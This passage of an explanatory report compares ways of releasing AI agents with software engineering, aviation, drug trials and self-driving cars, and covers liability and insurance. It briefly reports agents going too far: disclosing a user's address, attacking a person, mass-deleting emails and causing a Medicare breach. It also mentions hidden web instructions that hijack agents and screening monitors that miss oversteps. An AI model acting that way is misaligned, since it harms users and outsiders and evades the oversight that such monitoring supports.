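Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Any injured person can claim, including someone who never used the product. They must prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and it presumes a defect if the developer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely, although the developer may then rebut the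 presumption.

A developer also can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability. It doesn't owe less when a third party contributes to the harm, such as a criminal who hides instructions for an agent on a web page. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

The directive's main limitation is that it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover money wasted on the wrong shoes, or the disclosure of an address unless that leads to one of these harms. However, EU data protection law gives people a separate right to compensation for distress if they can prove a breach. A company like PocketOS would have no claim under the directive for its deleted database,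 because only individuals can claim and the data was used professionally.

A developer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence matters for early release because, if some faults appear only in real use, a developer could argue that it owes nothing to the first people those faults harm. A court might reply that a fault is discoverable if a small trial would have revealed it. The defence also gets weaker as reports come in, because the directive counts knowledge from the whole period in which the developer controls the product. A developer that runs an agent in its own cloud keeps that control after release.

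The two examples come out roughly like this:

| Loss | What the injured person must show | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoes, United States | A correctable error under the 1999 Act, or fault by the developer | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| Wrong shoes, EU | That they cancelled an online purchase in time | The shop, apart from postage |
| Address disclosed, nothing further happens, United States | Carelessness, and harm that a court recognises | The people who live there |
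| Address disclosed, nothing further happens, EU | A breach of data protection law, and damage such as distress | The company or person responsible for the breach, if they prove it |
| Address disclosed, resident injured, United States | Carelessness, foreseeability and causation | Uncertain |
| Address disclosed, resident injured, EU | A defect that caused the injury, with help from the presumptions | The developer, if the new directive applies |

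### What insurers will cover

Insurers could make liability better at preventing harm by charging careless developers higher premiums. Developers would pay these premiums every year, even if they never faced a large claim, so they would have a reason to improve before anyone gets hurt.

So far, some insurers have tried to limit their cover for harm involving AI. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One version removes cover for injuries and damaged property as well as for claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Another removes cover only for the second group, which includes some of the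 harms an agent with access to email is most likely to cause.

Other companies see a market in insuring AI. In 2025, Armilla began selling insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, to businesses for losses they suffer when an AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits.

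These policies are for businesses, so they do little for someone whose Muse orders the wrong shoes. They show that some insurers think they can price the risk. Others evidently doubt it, with good reason, because there is still no public count of how often agents cause harm. A very large developer can also avoid having to satisfy an insurer by paying most claims itself.

### How much of the harm a company pays for

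In the earlier example, agents cause about 3,000 failures a month. If each costs somebody $200, the monthly total is $600,000. If only one victim in 50 recovers the money, the company pays $12,000 of that.

Now suppose that extra checks costing $100,000 a month would prevent all these failures. They would be well worth having, because they would save other people $600,000. But the company would spend $100,000 to avoid paying $12,000, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to introduce them. In general, if people recover a share s of the total harm H, liability encourages a company to pay for a safeguard that prevents the harm only when the safeguard costs less than

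s × H

With s at 2%, the company is moving fast mostly at other people's expense.

A court could correct this by awarding each successful claimant $10,000, or 50 times their $200 loss, but courts don't usually award nearly that much for an honest mistake. Victims could also sue as a group, but OpenAI's 2025 terms made this difficult by requiring most US users to bring disputes individually, through arbitration. Bad publicity gives companies another reason to fix faults, as Meta's quick reply to Matt Robb suggests, but most people with a $200 complaint don't have an audience like his.

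Sometimes the person harmed can't identify anyone to sue. Scott Shambaugh might have had a defamation claim against the operator of the agent that attacked him, but the operator was anonymous and had deleted the server. The EU directive wouldn't have helped, since it doesn't cover damage to reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Irreversible harms, such as the disclosure of someone's home address, are harder to judge. Money can't fully compensate the person, but the prospect of paying damages could still make a developer more careful, as long as courts set them high enough. Courts have little to guide them in choosing the amount, because this kind of harm has no market price.

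Lawsuits are also slow compared with how quickly software spreads. Moffatt used the chatbot in 2022 and won in 2024. Amazon's case took nine months to reach a decision on a temporary order, and no court has decided the rest of it. Meta signed up more than 10 million people to Muse in about six weeks. A judgment two years after a release may make a company more careful with its next product, but it comes too late to protect people whom the first one harms in the meantime.

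Liability can give a company too little reason to be careful when the possible harm exceeds its assets. A start-up worth $5 million might have an agent with a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The average harm is $1 million, but the owners can lose no more than the company, so their average loss is $50,000. They would therefore lose money by buying a $200,000 safeguard, even if it were a bargain for everyone else. The EU directive allows, but doesn't require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, and such a scheme wouldn't make the start-up any more careful.

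Compulsory insurance, which Yoshua Bengio asked for at the UN Security Council, would deal with this more directly. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would want to examine the agent before agreeing to a price, and might refuse to cover it. The start-up could not release the agent until it had convinced someone outside the company that it was safe enough. Liability would then discipline the company, but only by bringing back a form of approval before release.

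## What software engineering shows about speed and reliability

Some of the software teams that release most often also have the fewest failed releases. This is the best evidence for Jensen Huang's view that the choice between speed and safety is a false one. Most people on both sides of the debate assume that taking the time to convince an outsider that an agent is safe makes it safer, and they disagree about whether the added safety is worth the delay.

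### How a team releases many times a day

On a fast team, a programmer who changes how a shop's website calculates delivery charges releases that change by itself. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release of 50 changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and someone then has to find which change caused the problem. Glyph adds that a bug generally costs more to fix the longer it goes undiscovered.

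Before a software change is released, a computer runs thousands of short tests, such as one that checks whether a 2 kg parcel still costs £5 to send. If any test fails, the change is not released.

The new version then goes to a small share of visitors, perhaps 1%, while everyone else keeps the old one, which engineers call a canary release. If the site has a million visits an hour and normally fails on 0.1% of them, the small group should see about 10 errors an hour. A new version that fails on 0.5% of visits produces about 50, far too many to be chance, and a program puts everyone back on the old version without waiting for an engineer. The fault has then caused about 40 extra errors, compared with the 4,000 it would have caused in the same hour on the whole site. But if the fault raised the failure rate only to 0.11%, the small group would see one extra error an hour, and the team would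 need days to notice.

Many teams also set an error budget, an agreed allowance of failure, and stop releases once they have used it up. Google's engineers popularised the idea in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. If a team promises that its site will work 99.9% of the time, the site can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If a bad release takes it down for 30 minutes, 13 remain. When those are gone, the team stops adding features and works on reliability until the site is back within its allowance. A bad release can delay the next few, so programmers who want to release quickly have a reason to care about tests.

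Software teams use error budgets because releases carry risk. With the same team and tools, releasing more often usually means breaking more. Better tests and faster rollbacks let the team release more often for the same amount of breakage.

### Fast teams and reliable teams

The largest body of evidence on speed and reliability in software comes from DORA, a research programme that began surveying people in software jobs in 2014 and has belonged to Google since 2018. DX's *An Inside Look at DORA* lists the four measures that made it well known. DORA measured speed by how often a team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users, and stability by the share of releases that cause a failure and how long the team takes to restore service. It now uses five measures, including a rework rate, which counts unplanned releases to fix problems users have run into.

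DORA repeatedly found that speed and stability went together. In its 2019 report, the best group of teams released 208 times as often as the worst, and their releases were about a seventh as likely to fail. But in 2024, the second-fastest of four groups had a failure rate of 20%, twice that of the third-fastest. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA dropped these performance tiers the following year and sorted teams into seven archetypes, using eight measures that include burnout.

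These results are good evidence that a team can be fast without being careless, but much weaker evidence that a slow team would become more reliable by speeding up. A well-run company may hire better programmers and buy better tools, which would improve both speed and stability. Or reliability may make speed possible, since a team whose releases rarely fail can release every day with little risk.

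DORA's survey method adds to the uncertainty because respondents volunteered and described their own teams. Harvey and Park (2025) invited people to spend 10 to 15 minutes on the survey, and in LinearB's *What does this year’s Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023 mean* (2023), DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, credits sponsors with helping to spread the word. People who respond to such an invitation are probably more interested in release practices than most. A team with poor monitoring could also report few failures because it doesn't notice them. Google Cloud itself encourages teams to replicate the findings and treat them as hypotheses for their own experiments.

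### What happened when AI wrote more of the code

AI lets programmers speed up without first improving their tests or rollbacks. DORA's 2024 report associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with an estimated 1.5% fall in the speed of delivery and a 7.2% fall in stability. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It associated AI adoption with faster delivery, but still with less stability. The report describes AI as amplifying a company's existing strengths and weaknesses.

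Harvey writes in *DORA 2025* that stability often suffers "if your foundation isn't solid". He told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, Sev (2026) highlights the report's advice to work in small batches and keep reliable rollbacks, since AI makes it tempting to submit huge blocks of code at once.

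The 2025 DORA report is the latest edition. According to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run a survey or publish an annual report that year. The 2025 report's data are already old for this subject. The technology writer Jennifer Riggins points out in an interview that 61% of its developers had never interacted with an AI agent (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*).

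DORA published a 2026 report on the financial return from AI-assisted programming. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, gives alarming figures, including a 242% rise in incidents per proposed code change and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These two figures are hard to reconcile with the post's statement that teams were completing more work, because together they would mean that the number of proposed changes had fallen by about half. The percentages may be averages over different sets of teams.

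The same post gives a more modest estimate, in which the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. Even that increase could matter a lot if the company also releases more often. A team that doubled its releases from 100 a month to 200 would go from five failures a month to 12.

Logs that companies' systems record automatically don't depend on people's memories. CircleCI, which sells tools for automatically building and testing software, analysed more than 28 million build and test runs, and daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises the results. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, but nearly all the gain went to the top teams. According to the summary, AI-generated code also breaks more often and takes longer to fix. Logs alone aren't enough to tell whether AI made teams faster or teams that were already improving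 used it more.

Some companies have had to rebuild their controls to keep up with the growing number of code changes. Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks because the monthly number had more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Anthropic went from merging about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September, Riggins notes. With 12 times as many changes, a company has to cut the failure rate per change to a twelfth to keep the number of failures the same.

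### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. That July it updated the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. Although it installed the new code in stages over several days, a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers and nobody checked, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

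The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, programmers moved the code that detected when an order was complete, and they didn't test Power Peg afterwards. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when they were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

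Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. This pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. At their average rate of growth, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

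Staff then rolled back the new code on the seven working servers. The old code left there responded to the same setting, so those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have caught the missed server. An automatic halt was the more important missing control, because it would have worked whatever the cause of the error. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data, and it had responded with fixes only for that problem.

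### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a small data file to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. The file made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and the computers crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't loaded it yet, but many of the others kept crashing before they could receive a repair, so somebody had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

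CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but CrowdStrike sent data files of this kind to everyone at once. An automatic check that should have rejected the file was also faulty. CrowdStrike had a good reason to hurry, since a description of a new attack is most useful before criminals launch it. But the file crashed machines almost as soon as they loaded it. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the other 99% would have been fine. The company has since started releasing these files in stages.

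The file was also a very small change. Releasing changes one at a time makes a fault easier to trace, but it doesn't limit how much damage the fault can do.

### Which of these methods work for agents

Developers can apply most of these methods to the software around an agent. If OpenAI adds a tool for editing calendars, it can release that tool separately to a few thousand people and remove it if something goes wrong.

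When a developer replaces one model with another, the agent may behave differently in every task at once. Engineers can't look through a list of edits to find the one that made the agent more willing to send an email without asking.

Automated tests are also less conclusive for agents than for conventional software. A test can check the delivery charge for a 2 kg parcel against the one right answer. But an agent may handle the same request differently on two occasions, and somebody has to decide whether a polite but slightly misleading email to a landlord counts as a failure.

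Automatic halts carry over well from software engineering to AI agents. A program outside the agent could stop it after, say, 20 deletions in a minute, which would have saved most of Summer Yue's emails. For programming agents, Shadowcat, a software consultancy, recommends the stricter limit of keeping passwords and keys for live systems out of any code repository that an AI tool can read. But a halt that counts actions can't prevent harm from a single action, as when Muse gave out its user's address in an ordinary message sent at normal speed.

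Error budgets work for agents when the failures are minor and roughly alike. A developer could reasonably allow 500 wrong orders per million purchases and pause new features once errors exceed that limit. Few people would accept an allowance of 500 disclosed addresses, and it would make no sense to count those in the same total as wrong orders. The developer could set a separate budget of zero for serious harms, so that every such incident halts releases until engineers understand it. That would be a good rule, but it only works for incidents the developer learns about.

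### A small release with a slow alarm

Canary releases also rely on finding out quickly. Suppose a developer gives a new version of an agent to 100,000 people, and it causes one harm a day for every 10,000 of them. That makes 10 harms a day. In general,

total harm = people × harms per person per day × days until the developer stops it

If the developer finds the fault within a day, the total is 10. If the harm falls on outsiders, who don't know whom to tell, and takes 50 days to surface, the total is 500. That is twice the total from releasing the same agent to 2.5 million people and finding the fault in a day.

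The delay can also mislead the developer into giving the agent to everyone, because after two weeks with no reported problems, the trial looks like a success.

| Who has the agent | Harms a day | Days until discovery | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 people | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 2.5 million people | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| 100,000 people for 14 days, then 2.5 million | 10, then 250 | 50 | 9,140 |

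A fifty-day delay in noticing a harm is plausible, given that OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice what its agent had done to the Medicare website. A developer can tolerate a delay that long if it keeps the group very small and waits. With 1,000 people, the agent would cause one harm every 10 days on average. The developer would notice the first after about 60 days, when the agent would have caused about six.

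Neither of the big consumer agents was released on a schedule like that. More than 10 million people had set up a Muse within 43 days of its launch, too soon for anyone to have discovered a harm that took 50 days to surface, even if it began on launch day. OpenAI waited 64 days before opening Dots to all Plus subscribers, so by then it could have learned of such harms only if they began in the first two weeks.

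Meta and OpenAI can choose who gets a new version of an agent and withdraw it within minutes, much as a website's owners can. Whether they would notice a failure in time depends on what the agent was doing. If it garbles a document or buys the wrong shoes, the user will probably notice within days and can usually fix the mistake. Developers could release features like these nearly as fast as a website's owners release changes. But a developer may never hear about a false or indiscreet message sent to a stranger, and couldn't recall the message if it did. Before giving more people a feature that messages strangers, the developer should wait at least as long as a stranger's complaint would take to arrive.

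## What aviation, medicine and self-driving cars do before release

Aircraft makers and drug companies have to gather much of their evidence before the public takes the risk, and an outside authority has to accept it. Complaints after release are a tolerable way to find out that an agent orders the wrong shoes, but nobody would accept finding out that way that an airliner's controls can fail. Yoshua Bengio has this kind of certification in mind when he asks governments to license advanced AI. Certification has made flying and medicine much safer, although both fields have had failures that a regulator of agents could easily repeat.

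### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and work out the consequences. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure has to be, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly |
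|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from dividing a limit for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that an airliner's systems should together cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 failures could each cause an accident, each must occur less than once in a billion hours.

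No manufacturer could demonstrate such a rate by flying. The rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 1,000 years at 3,000 hours a year each. Engineers rely on independent backups instead. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. For the same reason, the FAA doesn't normally accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

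Backup systems can fail without anyone noticing, so manufacturers also have to eliminate hidden faults where they can and limit how long the others can last. The FAA accepts that testing complex software exhaustively may be impossible, so manufacturers instead check that they have correctly specified what the software should do and that it does it. They check more rigorously where a failure would be worse.

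The severity scale is a sensible model for agents, and resembles separate error budgets for wrong orders and disclosed addresses. Independent backups are useful too. Suppose an agent oversteps on 1 action in 1,000, and a screening program misses 17% of those cases, as Anthropic's did in one test. About 1 action in 5,900 would then be an undetected overstep. A second program with the same miss rate would reduce that to about 1 in 35,000, but only if the two programs' misses were independent. Two models with similar training may well fail on the same message.

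The FAA's approach to software is harder to copy for AI agents. It relies on engineers specifying what a flight computer should do with each input, and nobody has a complete specification of how an agent should handle a task such as replying to a landlord.

### What the 737 MAX's certificate missed

The Boeing 737 MAX had been certified for less than two years when Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the fullest account of how the aircraft was approved, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation.

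The MAX's larger engines made it less stable than earlier 737s in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle of the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

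Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. It had also assumed that pilots would deal with any malfunction in time, although most didn't know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

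The FAA relies on such employees because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything itself. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure".

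Much of the pressure came from a rival Airbus aircraft, the A320neo. Boeing's senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

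Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as evidence that the rules were flawed. The system was weakest where it relied on Boeing to volunteer bad news. A regulator of AI agents would have the same problem, probably in a worse form, because few people outside the leading AI companies can examine a model closely. It would need its own access to the agent and the right to see every test result, including those the developer would rather not submit.

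Congress responded in 2020 with a law on certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how pilots will respond. If a design depends on the crew's reaction, the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears and that pilots will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If it can't, it has to change the task or the system. An approval prompt also depends on a person's reaction. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, so under a rule like the FAA's the developer could not count the prompt as a safeguard against such commands.

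### Investigating crashes and collecting near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board, an agency separate from the FAA, investigates air accidents in the United States. It neither certifies aircraft nor writes the rules, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises manufacturers. Its investigators use flight recorders and publish their findings, so every airline and manufacturer can learn from one company's crash. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the people involved to cooperate.

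Agents that run in a developer's cloud could leave an even better record, because the developer can log each action. But Meta itself looked into the Matt Robb case, and OpenAI is reviewing its own agents' tests. An independent investigator with access to the logs could tell competitors what went wrong before their agents did the same thing.

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, when MCAS also pushed its nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut the power. The captain later reported several warnings but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew took off without that information.

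The US has collected this kind of information nationally since 1976, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 into a mountain near Washington in December 1974, which killed all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain a few weeks earlier, but the warning never reached TWA.

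The FAA's first reporting programme, in 1975, received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union proposed that NASA collect the reports instead, since it had expertise in human error and no power to punish anyone. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports and removes the names.

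Under conditions set out by NASA, pilots who unintentionally break a rule can also avoid a penalty if they report it within 10 days and have had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 voluntary safety reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 234 reports. It expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023 and called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A rise in reports could also mean that flying had become more dangerous, so the reports are much better for discovering problems than for measuring them. An older article by the news organisation InvestigateWest found that staff reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%.

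Nobody can say exactly how many crashes the system has prevented, but a similar one for agents would be cheap, and employees of AI companies could use it to report near misses. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team recorded it. A 10-day limit, with some protection for companies that met it, would have given OpenAI a reason to report the breach sooner.

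The people who receive agents' messages would be harder to reach than pilots, since they may not know that an agent was involved.

### Drug trials

Outsiders supervise the staged release of a new drug. Before the first human trial in the United States, the company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from laboratory and animal studies, and an ethics board has to approve the plan. Phase 1 is typically used to find a safe dose and involves 20 to 100 people. Up to several hundred patients receive the drug in phase 2, and usually between 300 and 3,000 in phase 3. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell it.

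Thalidomide is the best-known example of why someone outside the company should decide whether a product is released. Companies sold it as a sedative in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence, and the agency never approved the drug as a sedative. But the manufacturer gave samples to American doctors for loosely supervised trials, which harmed a small number of children. Congress tightened the rules on drug testing and approval in 1962.

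The control group may be the part of a drug trial most useful to developers of agents. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack in a given year without a drug, and the drug raises that to 2%. A doctor couldn't tell from one patient whether the drug was responsible. But a year-long trial with 1,500 people in each group would record about 15 heart attacks without the drug and 30 with it.

A developer could do the same with a new version of an agent by giving it to a random half of its early users, leaving the others with the old one, and surveying people who received messages from each. Comparing the answers would reveal harm that nobody had thought to report. If 30 of 1,500 people (2%) reported a false message from the old version and 60 of 1,500 (4%) reported one from the new version, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance.

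Drug trials often take more than five years in all, though, and sick people may die waiting. In the 1980s, AIDS patients protested until the FDA gave them earlier access to experimental drugs. A five-year trial of a shopping agent would be pointless, because the developer would have replaced the model several times before the trial ended.

Even a phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients can miss a side effect rarer than about 1 in 1,000 (by the rule of three), so monitoring has to continue after approval. Participants in a drug trial agree to risk their own health, but a trial of an agent that sends email also involves everyone it writes to, which makes consent harder to obtain.

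### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 article.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays needed a far stronger beam, with a metal target in front of it. On an earlier model, physical safety devices cut off the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left that job mostly to software.

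In Texas in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software didn't fully register the correction, and the patient received a dose roughly 100 times too strong. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and the machine paused. It often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again.

AECL's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but it didn't explain the figure, so nobody could check the reasoning and the number was weak evidence of safety. When hospitals reported injuries, the company at first insisted that the machine could not have caused an overdose. After one accident in Ontario, it blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It modified the machine and said it was now much safer, but more overdoses followed.

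The earlier machine had contained the same software error, but its physical safety devices had prevented overdoses. AECL could therefore learn almost nothing from years of safe use about whether the software was safe without those devices. Developers of agents could easily misread a safe record in the same way. If users must approve every message and no addresses leak, a developer may conclude that the agent can send messages without approval. The developer should first count how often users stopped a message that would have leaked an address.

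### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This partly answers an objection companies often raise, that approval can't keep up with software that changes every few weeks.

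*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how this worked for Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

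A plan for a shopping agent might let the developer replace the model if the new one asked before every purchase in 3,000 tests and resisted attacks at least as well as the old one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent would have failed the second condition, because in one test it resisted fewer attempts to steal private data than the newer version of Operator. It also had new tools, which a plan for Operator might not have covered. OpenAI could then have applied for a new approval or released the better model without the new tools.

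Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome a proposal to allow such plans for medical devices in the European Union. But they point out that a plan can include only changes the company already anticipates, and that in American companies' experience, much depends on what the regulator will accept. They think the plans don't suit systems that keep learning, or agents that consult databases whose contents change. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, but doesn't specify how much detail companies must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

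A narrow plan would still cover many of the updates developers make to an agent. New models with unexpected abilities are the harder cases, and they most merit a fresh look.

### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are probably the closest comparison, because they also use machine learning and act among strangers who haven't agreed to take part. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

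On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, but here it made her injuries worse because the software didn't recognise that she was under the car.

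Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. Staff tried to show officials a video of the whole incident, but the connection was poor and they didn't mention the dragging aloud, according to lawyers Cruise hired to investigate. A written report to federal regulators also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company halted its driverless cars across the country. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

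Waymo expanded more gradually and published its results. In its first million driverless miles, it had two collisions that would typically be reported to police, according to Waymo (2023). Its driverless total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and was 271.3 million by the end of June. Starting slowly has not prevented Waymo from growing to about 50 million miles every three months.

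The latest figures from Waymo compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is far too large to be luck. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes.

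Waymo made the comparison itself, but its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work. The results cover surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo had to adjust its injury figures for crashes that people never reported.

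Waymo doesn't yet give a separate rate for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Even if its cars had never been involved in a fatal crash, 271 million miles of driving would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for American drivers.

Two companies are a small sample. Cruise's worst crash began with another driver's mistake, and Waymo may never have faced a situation that unusual. Both companies also had California's permission to operate, so permits alone don't explain the difference. Waymo's approach is still worth copying. It limited where the cars could go, widened the area as evidence came in, and published a rate that people could compare with a baseline.

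Developers can limit the tools an agent uses, much as Waymo limited the roads its cars drove on. Finding a human benchmark for agents is harder, because no agency counts how often people email the wrong person. A developer could start by giving human assistants the same 100 tasks that OpenAI gave Operator and comparing the number of serious errors.

Waymo also uses the comparison with human drivers to argue against waiting for perfection. It cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong for driving because about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. It is weaker for shopping agents because the tasks they replace are mostly tedious rather than dangerous.

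### Does the comparison hold?

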